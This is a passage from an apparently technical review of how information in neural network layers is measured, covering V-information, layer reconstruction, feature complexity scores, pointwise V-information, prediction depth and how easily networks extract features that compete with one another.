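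Dubois and colleagues also measured V-minimality in 562 convolutional networks that had all fitted CIFAR-10 almost perfectly. Networks whose representations had more V-information about arbitrary labels tended to have a larger gap between training and test loss. The rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was 0.50, so in about three out of four pairs of networks, the one with more of this information had the larger gap. For the gap in accuracy, the correlation was 0.47. The best of the other measures was sharpness, the sensitivity of the training loss to small changes in the weights. Its correlation was 0.39 in their runs and 0.48 in the earlier study on which they based their experiment.

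### How irrelevant information rises and falls

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby claimed that networks first fit the labels and then compress the input. Kleinman, Achille and colleagues (2020), in *Usable Information and Evolution of Optimal Representations During Training*, looked for the same pattern with a limited decoder. Their measure, usable information, estimates V-information on held-out data, using small neural networks as decoders.

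The first task came from neuroscience. A subject sees a checkerboard of red and green squares and two targets, one red and one green, and has to reach for the target that matches the checkerboard's dominant colour. The targets swap sides at random, so the correct direction is independent of the dominant colour. The network received the proportions of the two colours in the checkerboard and the colour of each target, and had to output the direction. It needed the dominant colour to work out the direction, but could discard it afterwards.

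The smallest network had five layers of 10, 7, 5, 4 and 3 ReLU units. After training, its last layer had 1 bit of usable information about direction and almost none about colour, while earlier layers still had some colour information. Larger versions of the task, with 10 colours and 10 directions or 20 of each, gave similar results.

The starting weights affected what the last layer retained. When Kleinman and colleagues trained the networks to report the colour for 20 epochs before training them to report the direction, the last layer kept some of the colour information. With longer pretraining, it kept more, and the networks did worse on new examples.

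On CIFAR-10, they trained ResNet-18, an image classifier, to report only whether the number of an image's class was even or odd. This groups birds with ships and cats with trucks. The answer contains 1 bit of information, while the class contains 3.32 bits. Usable information about the class first rose above the 1 bit needed for the answer, although the network never saw the class labels. Around epoch 100, this information fell until the last layer had no more than the even-or-odd answer provides.

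This forgetting happened with batches of 64 or 128 images but not with 256 or more. It happened with initial learning rates of 0.05 to 0.1, but at 0.01 the information about the class rose and stayed high. Kleinman and colleagues attribute the forgetting to the regularizing effect of small batches and large learning rates. But for the same number of epochs, large batches mean fewer updates and low learning rates mean smaller ones, so some of the networks that didn't forget may not have trained far enough to do so.

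The pattern was not universal. A different convolutional network forgot most, but not all, of the surplus information. On CIFAR-100, where the network had to sort 100 classes into 20 groups of similar ones, there was no visible rise and fall. Kleinman and colleagues suggest, as one explanation, that these groups are already meaningful. A network may be able to recognize a group without telling its members apart, but it probably has to recognize birds and cats to sort them by an arbitrary number.

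To produce the rise artificially, they trained a network on the 100 classes for the first 20 epochs and on the groups after that. Validation accuracy increased from 83.5% to 85.6%. They take this as evidence that learning details and then discarding them helps. But the pretrained network also had more informative labels to learn from, which could explain the improvement by itself. In the checkerboard task, pretraining on the irrelevant variable made the results worse.

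Kleinman and colleagues present their findings as consistent with the 2017 theory. They avoid the main objection to it by using ReLU networks and no bins. But the 2017 claim concerned all information about the input, whereas this experiment measured information about one chosen variable, using one kind of decoder. The information about the class that a small neural network could read from the last layer fell during training, but the exact mutual information between that layer and the class remains 3.32 bits throughout, as long as different images have different vectors in the layer.

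### Recovering a layer's own input

Spiridonov and colleagues measured how much of its immediate input each layer preserves, so they didn't have to choose a variable to follow, as Kleinman and colleagues did. They studied convolutional networks, in which each layer applies the same filters to many small patches of its input and outputs one number per filter for each patch. They fitted a linear decoder to reconstruct a patch from these numbers, using one patch from each of 40,000 images, and calculated the decoder's R² on patches from 8,000 other images.

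In seven of nine networks trained on ImageNet photographs, R² for layers that read patches wider than a single position fell from about 1 in the first layer to between 0.1 and 0.4 in the last, a pattern that resembles progressive compression. The number of principal components needed to cover 98% of the patches' variance, divided by the number of filters, predicted R² more consistently than depth did. For example, four layers in ResNet-50 each have 128 filters and read patches of 1,152 numbers, but their R² values were 0.52, 0.85, 0.52 and 0.38. Their ratios of components to filters were 6.9, 3.5, 6.8 and 7.6, so the layer with the least varied input was the easiest to invert.

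Training had little effect on these averages. When Spiridonov and colleagues replaced a layer's filters with random ones and kept the same patches, the average R² changed by between −0.04 and 0.10, depending on the network. The random filters preserved slightly more than the trained ones in 10 of 13 networks (the nine ImageNet networks and four trained on CIFAR). The fall in recoverability with depth is therefore weak evidence that training causes a layer to discard its input, because an untrained layer of the same shape loses about as much. A third set of filters, trained for reconstruction, preserved more than either in nearly every layer, so the number of filters alone does not account for the whole loss.

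These results depend on the linear decoder. In 20 layers, Spiridonov and colleagues also tried decoders with a hidden layer, which had up to 16 times as many units as the layer had filters. They had decided in advance that widening the hidden layer from 4 to 16 times the number of filters should change R² by less than 0.01 in at least 80% of cases, but it did so in only 63%. All the cases with a ratio below 1 met this threshold, but only 44% of those with a ratio of 1 or more did, and there wider decoders kept recovering more. The reported values for such layers are therefore lower bounds. The comparison with random filters is more robust, since the sign of the difference was the same with the linear decoder as with the widest one in 18 of the 20 layers.

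### Does a network compute probabilities or copy its inputs?

Successful reconstruction can also be the main result. Kalburge and Lengyel (2025) asked in *When sufficiency is insufficient* whether networks that handle uncertain evidence well represent the *posterior*, the probability distribution of a hidden quantity given the observations. Orhan and Ma had suggested that they do. In one test, a network learned to combine two noisy cues, and its frozen hidden layer then became part of a larger network that also received a third cue. The larger network performed optimally, as it should if the hidden layer represents how uncertain the first two cues are.

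Kalburge and Lengyel point out that a layer that copied the two cues would pass the same test. The posterior is a function of the inputs, so a powerful enough decoder can always calculate it from a copy. Their *functional information bottleneck* therefore requires that one decoder be able to recover the posterior from the hidden layer and that another be unable to recover the inputs from it.

They tested this on tasks with a known posterior. In *cue combination*, two groups of 50 simulated neurons respond to the same hidden value, and the network has to estimate it. In *coordinate transformation*, the groups respond to different values, and the network has to estimate their sum. In *Kalman filtering*, the network has to use noisy measurements to track a hidden value that changes over 40 time steps. For comparison, they built a "copycat" network that copies its inputs and a benchmark network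 that encodes only the posterior.

In the first two tasks, decoders recovered the posterior well from the trained networks. But they usually recovered the inputs about as well from these networks as from the copycat, so the networks had mostly reformatted their inputs without compressing them. In the tracking task, a recurrent network with 13 hidden units lost some information about earlier measurements, though less than the optimal solution would. The posterior was harder to decode from this network than from either comparison network, and became harder to decode during training. Reducing the network to 5 units did not make it represent uncertainty any better than the copycat.

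Kalburge and Lengyel also consider a weaker standard, under which a layer may keep other information as long as a linear decoder can read the posterior. The cue combination networks met this standard, but so did the copycat. In coordinate transformation, the linear decoder did better on the trained network than on the copycat, but the gap between linear and nonlinear decoders did not differ significantly from the gap in untrained networks. There was little evidence that the tracking networks met the standard.

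The evidence that the networks are not minimal is fairly strong, because decoders reconstructed the inputs, which is possible only if the information is there. The failure to find the posterior in the tracking network is weaker evidence, because a better decoder might have found it. Kalburge and Lengyel used large decoders to reduce this risk. But if only a very large decoder can recover the inputs, a simpler circuit that reads the same layer may be unable to use them. Kalburge and Lengyel leave the effect of decoder size to future work.

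It is also unsurprising that these networks kept their inputs. In the first two tasks, the hidden layer had 200 units for 100 inputs, so its size did not force it to compress them. Training minimized squared error, which rewards a network for outputting the posterior mean but not for representing the rest of the posterior.

### Discarded or only unreadable?

A failed reconstruction, like a probe's high loss, does not show that the information is missing, because a larger decoder might still recover it. If the larger decoder also fails, the question remains open.

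Spiridonov and colleagues could check this exactly for black-and-white patches of 3 × 3 pixels, which have only 512 possible values. They added noise to the encoders' outputs and calculated both the remaining information and the best possible decoder. The rank correlation between R² and the remaining information was 0.97 for the best decoder and 0.85 for a linear one. But when they compared encoders trained for a task with random encoders, which is close to the comparison in their main experiments, the linear decoder's R² was higher for the encoder with more information in only 68% of pairs, compared with 90% for the best decoder.

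The remaining disagreement arises instead because R² depends mainly on the directions in which the patches vary most, while mutual information also reflects small variations that the noise does not hide. A second check used simulated Gaussian patches, for which the best decoder is linear, so a weak decoder could not explain any disagreement. In two of four layers, the trained filters still had less mutual information with the input than random filters but a higher R² at low noise.

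A common control is to shuffle the targets, so that the decoder has nothing real to learn. This can reveal that a decoder memorizes, but not that it is too weak. Spiridonov and colleagues' version is also hard to interpret. Its average R² on held-out patches was 0.12 for the widest decoders, although no decoder should predict shuffled targets better than a constant would. Perhaps their measure of variance includes differences between the averages of the patches' coordinates, which a decoder can learn even from shuffled data.

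Running the same decoder on a layer that certainly keeps the information would be more useful. The copycat and the filters trained for reconstruction provide this comparison to some extent, but they may store the information in an unusually convenient form. A stricter control would be a network that is invertible by design and trained on the same task as the network under study. If the decoder's performance falls as much in the invertible network as in the ordinary one, the fall is not evidence that the ordinary network lost information.

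Showing that a layer has lost information about a feature requires finding two realistic inputs that differ in the feature but produce the same activations, because no decoder can tell such inputs apart. The inputs have to be realistic because a decoder can rule out unrealistic ones. In a convolutional layer with 128 filters and patches of 1,152 numbers, there are at least 1,024 independent ways to change a patch without affecting the output, but most of the changed patches would never occur in a real photograph. A decoder that takes into account what real patches look like might therefore still recover the original. For the network that sorted images into even and odd classes, a suitable pair would be an image of a cat and an image of a truck with the same vector in the last layer. If the two vectors are very close but not identical, the information about the class is still there, but reading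 it requires a decoder that is sensitive to tiny differences.

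## Does decodability track how hard a feature is to extract?

Linear decoders can often read a feature from a network's later layers but not from its earlier ones. This suggests that the feature is hard to extract from the input. Difficulty here means depth, the number of layers that must process the input before a linear decoder can read the feature. The number of labels a probe needs is a different quantity, and it affects description length.

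*Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity* (Fel, Béthune and colleagues, 2024) turned this idea into a score and calculated it for 10,000 features of an image classifier.

### A complexity score for 10,000 features

The classifier was a ResNet-50, which they trained for 90 epochs on ImageNet and which had an accuracy of 78.9% on validation images. They extracted the features from its penultimate layer, the last one before the class scores. A network may use more features than it has neurons, so they used *dictionary learning*, which describes each activation vector as a weighted sum of directions from a large fixed set:

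T ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

All images share the same directions d, but each image has its own weights z, and neither may contain negative numbers. Each weight is a real-valued feature. For example, one might be large for images with whiskers and zero for all others. The layer has 2,048 neurons, so there were about five features per neuron. When Fel and colleagues replaced the activation vectors with these weighted sums, more than 99% of the network's predictions stayed the same.

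For a feature z and a network with n layers, the *complexity score* is

K = 1 − (1/n) Σ Iᵥ(T_ℓ → z)

where the sum runs over the layers and V contains linear decoders. A feature that linear decoders can read from every layer has a K near 0, and one that they can read only at the end has a K near 1. (A sentence in the main text describes a high score as a sign of easy access, but the formula and the appendix give the opposite meaning.)

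Fel and colleagues calculated K on 20,000 validation images, sorted the features into 150 clusters and examined 30 of them. Features with low scores responded to sky, sea, lines, blurred backgrounds and watermarks. Those with middling scores responded to signs of poor image quality and to parts of people, although ImageNet has no class for people. Features for ears and curves had high scores, and those for whiskers and insect legs had the highest. This order is plausible because a single pixel gives evidence of colour, whereas recognizing a whisker requires following a thin line across the image.

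They then compared the 100 simplest features with the 100 most complex. The simple ones were almost fully present after the third block of layers, and the network's residual connections carried them to the end with little change. The network built up the complex ones gradually. A second ResNet-50 with a new dictionary showed the same pattern.

Complex features also tended to become readable later in training. For each feature of the finished network, Fel and colleagues measured how well a linear decoder could read it from the penultimate layer after each epoch:

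Λ = 1 − (1/e) Σ Iᵥ(T⁽ⁱ⁾ → z)

Here T⁽ⁱ⁾ is the penultimate layer after epoch i, and e is the number of epochs. The correlation between K and Λ was close to 0.5.

Finally, Fel and colleagues measured how important each feature was to the network's predictions. The network's final step is linear, so each feature contributes its value times a weight to the score of the predicted class. A feature's importance is the average size of this contribution. Complex features did not tend to be less important than simple ones after the first epoch, but they did by the end of training. Accuracy still fell noticeably as Fel and colleagues removed more complex features, so these features mattered collectively.

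They also extracted a new set of features after every epoch. The average K rose quickly and then levelled off, but the average for the most important 1% of features fell. They compare this to sedimentation, in which the network gradually moves its most important features to earlier layers.

### What else can change the score

K measures depth only if each layer represents every feature as linearly as it can. A network might compute a feature in its second layer but store it in a nonlinear form until the fifth, which would make K too high. Fel and colleagues consider the assumption reasonable for a trained network but say it clearly fails early in training.

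This makes the sedimentation result harder to interpret. K could fall because the layers get better at presenting features linearly, even if the network computes the features no earlier than before. If this were the whole explanation, we would expect the average K to fall as well, and it didn't. Another possible explanation is that the network came to rely on different, simpler features without moving any feature to an earlier layer. Each epoch had its own set of features, so the most important 1% after epoch 20 need not be the same features as after epoch 90.

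The score also depends on the feature's variance. For the Gaussian decoders in this study, V-information equals the variance of z times R². The following table shows the effect for five imaginary features in a network with four layers:

| Feature | R² in layers 1 to 4 | Variance | K |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 1 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.8 |
| C | 0, 0, 0, 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 |
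| D | 0, 0, 0.8, 0.8 | 1 | 0.6 |
| E | 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | 1 | 0.6 |

A and B are equally easy to read, but their scores are very different. B has the same score as C, which is readable only in the last layer. D and E also show that an average cannot distinguish a feature that appears halfway through the network from one that is half readable throughout.

Fel and colleagues argue that the variance of z is typically around 1, because they centre and scale the input data and because batch normalization and residual connections tend to preserve this scale. But these steps affect the scale of activations, and z is a weight in a dictionary. Doubling a direction d and halving its weight z leaves the sum unchanged and divides the variance of z by four. The appendix mentions no step that standardizes z. It reports that K stayed between 0 and 1 in practice, which rules out very large variances for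 readable features but not small ones, since a small variance only moves K closer to 1.

Rare features are especially likely to have low variance. A feature that has the value 3 in 10% of images and 0 in the rest has a variance of 0.81. If it appears in only 1% of images, its variance is 0.09. With an R² of 0.8 in every layer, K is 0.35 for the common feature and 0.93 for the rare one. Sky and sea appear in photographs of many classes, while whiskers and insect legs belong to a few kinds of animal, so rarity may account for part of the difference between these two groups. Dividing each V-information by the variance of z would solve the problem, since K would then be 1 minus the average R².

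The variance could also produce some of the correlation between K and Λ, because it appears in both. The paper does not mention this possibility, which follows from the two formulas. Suppose a feature's average R² over layers is either 0.3 or 0.7, its average R² over epochs is also 0.3 or 0.7, and its variance is 0.4 or 1.2. The two values of each quantity are equally likely, and the three quantities are independent. How early in the network a feature becomes readable is then unrelated to how early in training it does, but the correlation between K and Λ is still 0.56. If the variance is instead 0.6 or 1, the correlation is 0.27. The two scores also share one term, the V-information in the penultimate layer at the end of training, but this matters less because it is only one of 90 terms in Λ.

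Importance has a similar connection to K. Fel and colleagues note that if two features have the same weight in the class score, the one that appears in more images contributes more on average. That feature also tends to have a larger variance and therefore a lower K. But this effect alone would probably have produced a link between importance and K after the first epoch too, and there was none.

K also seems to capture more than variance. When Fel and colleagues added noise to the images, high-K features changed more than low-K ones. If a high K only reflected small values, these features should have changed less. High-K features were also less redundant, meaning that hiding some of the layer's neurons affected them more. The general ranking from colours to whiskers is therefore credible, but the individual scores and the correlation of 0.5 are less reliable.

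Finally, this network computes all 10,000 features, so the study can rank only features the network has learned and omits any that are too hard for it.

### Features that a network computes equally well

Nobody knows exactly how hard it is to recognize whiskers. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024) avoids this problem by using features constructed to have known difficulty. The input was a string of 32 random binary digits. The easy feature was the value of one digit, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four other digits was odd. The hard feature requires a larger network, more training steps and more examples than the easy one. A four-layer network trained to output both features reached perfect accuracy on new inputs for each.

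In *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) then measured how much of the variance in the penultimate layer's activations each feature explained. Their regression predicted the activations from the feature, which is the reverse of probing. The easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one around 5%.

A linear decoder can nevertheless read both features perfectly from this layer, because the network's last step is linear. Both labels are equally common, so the V-information is close to 1 bit for each. Readability in a single layer therefore does not show how hard a feature was to compute. Comparing layers is more informative. At the input, a linear decoder gets 1 bit about the easy feature and 0 bits about the hard one, for the same reason as in the XOR example. Even in an untrained network, a linear decoder could read the easy feature from the penultimate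 layer with at least 98% accuracy. A score that averages over layers, such as K, should rank these two features correctly.

A feature that accounts for a larger share of the variance withstands noise better. Suppose one coordinate of a layer is 3.16 or −3.16, depending on the easy feature, and another is 1 or −1, depending on the hard one. The first coordinate has ten times the variance of the second. Without noise, a linear decoder decodes both features perfectly. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1, it gets the easy feature wrong 0.08% of the time and the hard one 16% of the time.

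Lampinen and colleagues found two reasons for the difference in variance. The first is that the network learned the easy feature earlier. When they trained it on the hard feature before adding the easy one, the gap narrowed but did not close. The second is that a network can compute a hard feature in several ways. For example, it can compute XOR as "a or b, but not both" or as "a without b, or b without a", and these leave different intermediate results in the activations. To include all such results, they measured the variance explained by the full pattern of the four relevant digits. This hardly narrowed the gap when the network learned both features together. When it learned the hard feature first, the gap disappeared, and in some cases the hard feature had a slight advantage.

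Frequency also matters, since features present in 10% of the training examples explained less variance than equally difficult features present in 50%. Part of this difference follows from how variance is calculated. If a binary feature shifts the activations by a fixed amount, the variance it explains is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is how often it is present. This is 0.09 for the rare feature and 0.25 for the common one, so the rare one would explain only 36% as much even if the network represented both in the same way.

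The advantage of easy features also has exceptions. Fully trained networks represented the hard feature slightly more strongly when trained with moderate dropout and the Adam optimizer. An object's colour explained more variance than its shape in convolutional networks without residual connections, but shape explained more in ResNets, even though both kinds of network learned colour fastest and shape slowest. When each image contained three objects and each question had only two possible answers, both kinds represented colour and texture more strongly than shape.

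Lampinen and colleagues also trained transformers to answer several questions about a sequence of letters. Just before the output, simpler features again explained more variance, as did features that the model had to report earlier in its answer. In the encoder, the part of the model that reads the input, no feature explained much variance. In another experiment, with strings of nested brackets as input, nesting depth explained the most variance at the end of the encoder, while the type of the first bracket, a much simpler feature, explained the most just before the output. The ranking of features by variance can therefore change within a single model. The models were trained on small artificial tasks, so the results may not carry over to large language models.

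The findings also bear on the score K from the ImageNet study. Lampinen and colleagues, two of whom also worked on that study, cite it as evidence of similar biases in larger models. But K measures how readable a feature is, while the controlled experiments measure how much of a layer's variance it occupies. If hard features also occupy little variance in ResNet-50, their weights z may vary less, which would raise K for reasons unrelated to depth. The ranking by K could then be right partly because of this effect. This is not certain, because the bias is reversed in ResNets.

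Methods that search for features can miss those with little variance. When Lampinen and colleagues reduced the penultimate layer to its two strongest directions of variation, the network still identified the easy feature perfectly, but it needed at least four directions to identify the hard one better than chance. They warn that sparse autoencoders, a popular form of dictionary learning, may also neglect such features because their training minimizes squared error. The dictionary for ResNet-50 minimized squared error too, so it may have left out some of the hardest features the network computes.

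The difficulty of extracting a feature also affects comparisons between networks. Under representational similarity analysis, two networks that both computed odd-or-even sums looked less similar to each other than each did to a network that computed only easy features. Lampinen and colleagues also trained new classifiers on a finished network's activations, using labels that the easy and hard features predicted equally well. When both features were highly predictive, the classifiers relied mainly on the easy one.

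In the most extreme case, a system could compute with a feature that no practical decoder can read. Lampinen and colleagues give the example of homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted data without decrypting it. Each intermediate result stays encrypted, so someone without the key could not read any of the features the system uses. Such calculations are too slow for many practical purposes, and there is no evidence that ordinary training produces anything like them.

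### The difficulty of single examples

K and the share of variance are both averages over many inputs, but a feature can be easy to read in one image and hard in another. A lion in short grass is easier to recognize than one half hidden behind a tree. Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, defined a version of V-information for a single example with input x and true label y:

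PVI(x → y) = −log₂ g[∅](y) + log₂ g′[x](y)

Here g is the best decoder in V that does not see the input, and g′ is the best one that does. *Pointwise V-information* (PVI) is therefore the number of bits by which seeing the input reduces the loss on this example. Its average over all examples is the ordinary V-information.

With three equally common labels, g gives each a probability of ⅓, a loss of 1.58 bits. If g′ gives the true label a probability of 0.95, the PVI is 1.51 bits. If it gives the true label 0.1, the PVI is −1.74 bits. PVI can be negative even though V-information is never negative, and a negative value does not always mean that the prediction is wrong. If 80% of photographs show a lion and g′ gives the label "lion" a probability of 0.6 for one of those photographs, the prediction is correct, but the PVI is −0.42 bits.

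Ethayarajh and colleagues fine-tuned BERT twice on each dataset, once with the inputs and once with empty text in their place, and compared the log probabilities on held-out examples. They used SNLI and MultiNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and CoLA, where it is to decide whether a sentence is grammatical. Correctly predicted examples had a higher average PVI than wrongly predicted ones, by 3.03 bits on SNLI, 2.87 on MultiNLI and 2.45 on CoLA. This is expected because both PVI and correctness depend on the probability of the true label.

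In all three datasets, errors began below a PVI of about 0.5 bits. Label frequencies largely explain this similarity, which Ethayarajh and colleagues present as something accuracy could not have revealed. A model can choose the wrong label only if it gives the true one a probability of at most ½. With three equally common labels, the PVI of a misclassified example is therefore at most 1.58 − 1 = 0.58 bits. With two labels with frequencies of 70% and 30%, the limit for the rarer one is 0.74 bits.

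Different models mostly have difficulty with the same examples. On SNLI, the correlation between the PVI values of different language models was above 0.80, and between BERT models with different random seeds it was above 0.85. On CoLA, which has less usable information for these models, the correlation between models was only 0.40 to 0.65. A single PVI value may therefore be mostly noise in a dataset that is hard for the models.

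A low PVI can also have causes other than difficulty. *Measuring Pointwise V-Usable Information In-Context-ly* (2023) interprets it as a sign that the input contains little information. Another possible cause is a wrong label. The sentence "Cynthia chewed." has one of the lowest values in CoLA, −3.51 bits. The dataset labels it ungrammatical, but Ethayarajh and colleagues think the label may be wrong. The model probably classified the sentence as grammatical without difficulty.

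A high PVI can likewise come from a shortcut. BERT's average PVI was between 1.06 and 1.31 bits for the three SNLI labels. Given only the second sentence of each pair, it still averaged between 0.55 and 0.59 bits, although nobody can tell from one sentence whether it follows from another. The people who wrote the sentences had left clues to the label in their wording. Shuffling the words of both sentences lowered PVI by less than 0.1 bits for each label. Much of SNLI is easy for BERT because the labels are partly predictable without the reasoning the task is supposed to require.

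PVI also depends on the dataset, as Zhang and colleagues point out. The review "That was great!" could have a different PVI among restaurant reviews than among film reviews, even with the same decoder family. Because these experiments fine-tuned all of BERT's weights, the results describe the whole model rather than a particular layer. To study a layer, one would replace x with the layer's activations and BERT with a probe.

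### Prediction depth

In *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021) measured an example's difficulty by the layer at which the network settles on its prediction. At every layer, including the input, they took the most common label among the example's 30 nearest neighbours in the training set. The *prediction depth* is the first layer from which this label always matches the network's final prediction. If the nearest neighbours give dog, cat, dog, cat, cat at layers 0 to 4 and the final prediction is cat, the prediction depth is 3. The match at layer 1 doesn't count because the label changes back to dog at layer 2.

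Baldock and colleagues tested three types of network on four image datasets. Photographs had greater average depths than pictures of clothing, and ambiguous or mislabelled images had greater depths than typical ones. Depths were similar across random seeds, and the two convolutional architectures agreed more closely with each other than with a fully connected network. Predictions with a small depth were more often correct, and different networks agreed on them more often.

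Networks also learned examples with a small prediction depth earlier in training. This supports the link that Fel and colleagues reported between a feature's complexity and the time it takes to learn, but only indirectly, because it concerns examples rather than features. Prediction depth does not contain the variance of a dictionary weight, so the problem with the correlation between K and Λ does not arise.

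Variance also affects prediction depth, because nearest neighbours depend on distance. In the experiment with binary digits, the easy feature explained over half of the variance and the hard one around 5%. The remaining 45% or so could largely determine which examples are neighbours, even though a linear decoder recovers the hard feature perfectly. An example could then have a large prediction depth because a feature explains little of the layer's variance, not because the network computes that feature late.

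Prediction depth and PVI can also disagree, because prediction depth uses the network's own answer and PVI uses the true label. Baldock and colleagues found images with a small prediction depth that many networks assigned to the same wrong class. These images are easy as measured by prediction depth, but a confident wrong answer gives a strongly negative PVI.

*Beyond Distribution Shift* (Murali, Puli and colleagues, 2023) connects prediction depth and V-information at the level of whole datasets. It compares a dataset that contains a misleading clue to the label with one that doesn't. Under certain assumptions, if the average prediction depth is lower with the clue, the V-information for convolutional networks is higher. Some assumptions are necessary because average depth and V-information can both be low. For example, if 90% of the labels are "no" whatever the input is, the nearest neighbours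 will almost always give "no" at every layer, so both measures are close to zero.

They also tested whether prediction depth can show which of two features a network will learn. Each training image had one picture above another, and either was enough to determine the label. After training a ResNet-18, they blanked out the top picture and measured the network's accuracy from the bottom one alone, where guessing would give 50%.

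| Top picture (average depth) | Bottom picture (average depth) | Accuracy from the bottom picture |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs (6.8) | Clothing (3.9) | 98.95% |
| Digits (2.2) | Clothing (3.9) | 50.75% |
| Photographs (6.8) | Japanese characters (5.0) | 98.30% |
| Digits (2.2) | Japanese characters (5.0) | 50.48% |
| Photographs (6.8) | Digits (2.2) | 99.5% |
| Japanese characters, one class marked with a white patch (1.1) | Digits (2.2) | 68.78% |

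When the bottom picture had the smaller depth, the network could classify the bottom picture almost perfectly. When the top picture had the smaller depth, the network learned little or nothing about the bottom one. The last row is less clear, because the result varied by about 20 percentage points between runs. The results are strong, but the differences in difficulty were also large. Most people would guess that digits are easier than photographs, so other measures of difficulty might have predicted the results equally well.

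Difficulty also depends on the network. Murali and colleagues describe images of digits with a white patch in the bottom left corner for even numbers and the bottom right for odd ones. A fully connected network learns to use the patch because it has a separate weight for each position. A Deep Sets network processes each part of the image separately and combines the results without regard to position, so it cannot tell left from right and has to learn the digits.

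## Does the network use what a decoder can read?

Murali and colleagues' results with paired pictures suggest that how easily a feature can be extracted influences whether a network comes to rely on it. But a decoder may also read features that don't affect the network's output.

### Competition between two features

*Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) starts from a mistake that McCoy and colleagues found in BERT. After being trained to classify whether one sentence implies another, BERT classified "the lawyer followed the judge" as implying "the judge followed the lawyer", because the sentences contain the same words. Relying on this overlap gave the right answer for 90% of the training pairs that had it. Yet probes can recover who did what to whom from BERT's vectors with over 90% accuracy, and a model that used this information would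 have avoided the mistake.

Lovering and colleagues reduced the problem to two binary features. The *target* feature always determines the label. The *spurious* feature usually accompanies the target in the training data, but it can also occur alone, and the label is then 0. These counterexamples are the only evidence against relying on the spurious feature. Lovering and colleagues varied how common they were and compared the results with the *relative extractability* of the target:

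relative extractability = description length of the spurious feature / description length of the target feature

They used the online code, so a high ratio means that the target is comparatively easy to learn.

In the first experiment, a small recurrent network read sequences of ten numbers. The spurious feature was the presence of the number 2, which took about 0.4 kbits to describe. There were four target features:

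| Target feature | Description length, kbits | Relative extractability |
|---|---|---|
| The sequence contains a 1 | 0.29 | 1.259 |
| The first two numbers are equal | 175.74 | 0.002 |
| Two neighbouring numbers are equal | 242.20 | 0.001 |
| The first and last numbers are equal | 397.64 | 0.001 |

When the target was the presence of a 1, the network made no errors once 0.1% of its 200,000 training examples were counterexamples. For the harder targets, it kept relying on the number 2 until counterexamples were much more common. When the target was whether the first and last numbers were equal, even a large share of counterexamples was not enough.

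The longest codes are hard to interpret as amounts of effort. Sending 200,000 binary labels without any model takes 200 kbits, and the codes for two of the targets are longer than this. Lovering and colleagues attribute the excess to overfitting on the small early blocks of data. An overfitted classifier makes confident mistakes, and each correct label to which it gives a probability of 1% takes 6.6 bits to send. A second way of measuring the hardest target gave 607 kbits instead of 398 but left the order of the four targets unchanged, so the ranking is more reliable than the numbers.

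The second experiment used 20 datasets of English sentences, in which a model had to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. In one dataset, the target feature was subject-verb agreement, and the spurious feature was a singular noun just before the verb. "The piano teachers of the lawyer wound the handyman" has both features. Changing "wound" to "wounds" creates a counterexample, because the sentence becomes ungrammatical but still has the singular noun before the verb.

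For each dataset, Lovering and colleagues found the smallest share of counterexamples at which the model was almost perfect (an F-score above 0.99). They then calculated the rank correlation between this share and description length across the datasets:

| Model | Relative extractability | Spurious feature's length alone | Target feature's length alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | −0.82 | −0.71 | 0.44 |
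| RoBERTa | −0.74 | −0.73 | 0.14 |
| T5 | −0.67 | −0.27 | 0.48 |
| Recurrent network with GloVe word vectors | −0.58 | −0.49 | 0.36 |
| GPT-2 | −0.50 | −0.45 | −0.08 |

The negative correlations mean that models needed fewer counterexamples when the target was easier to extract relative to the spurious feature. When the target was the easier of the two, models often learned the right rule without any counterexamples. For RoBERTa and GPT-2, though, the spurious feature's description length alone predicted the result almost as well as the ratio, so the ease of extracting the spurious feature seems to have mattered more for these models than the difficulty of extracting the target. The GloVe results are less clear because that model could learn only 11 of the 20 targets even in isolation.

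Lovering and colleagues trained all of each model's parameters when they measured extractability, so these description lengths measure how quickly the whole model learns a feature from its pre-trained starting point. This learning bias may differ from what a probe can read from a frozen layer of the pre-trained model.

The two sides of the comparison also overlap. In the language experiments, the target's description length came from training a model to separate sentences with both features from counterexamples, which the model also has to learn to do in the main task. This overlap could produce some correlation by itself, but it is unlikely to explain most of the observed correlation, because the target's description length correlated only weakly with the result. Lovering and colleagues acknowledge that they did not show that extractability causes use. Testing this would require making a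 feature easier to extract before the main training and checking whether the model then relies on it more.

### Predicting when a network switches features

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, turned the same idea into a numerical prediction. They treat a network as if it chose the shortest description of its training labels. With N training examples, a rule costs

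total length = length of the rule + N × average log loss with that rule

A simple rule has a low fixed cost, but a more accurate rule saves bits on every label. Suppose that a simple rule takes 100 bits to describe and has a loss of 0.5 bits per label, while a complex rule takes 1,000 bits and has a loss of 0.2. The complex rule becomes cheaper when

N > (1,000 − 100) / (0.5 − 0.2) = 3,000

This also suggests why counterexamples helped in the experiments by Lovering and colleagues. Suppose that 1% of 2,000 training examples are counterexamples and that the rest have either both features or neither, in equal numbers. A model that uses only the spurious feature loses about 0.07 bits per label, or 140 bits in total. It should switch to the target feature if describing that feature takes at most 140 bits more. With 10% counterexamples, the limit rises to about 750 bits. The theory therefore predicts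 that a harder target feature needs more counterexamples, as Lovering and colleagues found.

Marty and colleagues tested the theory on images of handwritten digits. The task was to classify each digit as smaller or greater than 5. Each image came from one of several artificial environments and contained three clues. The digit's shape was reliable in every environment. Its colour was a simpler clue, but the relation between colour and label depended on the environment. The third clue was a watermark in the last column of pixels, drawn from a set of random patterns specific to each environment. A network that memorized these patterns could identify the environment and predict the label better than from shape alone, but it might fail in a new environment.

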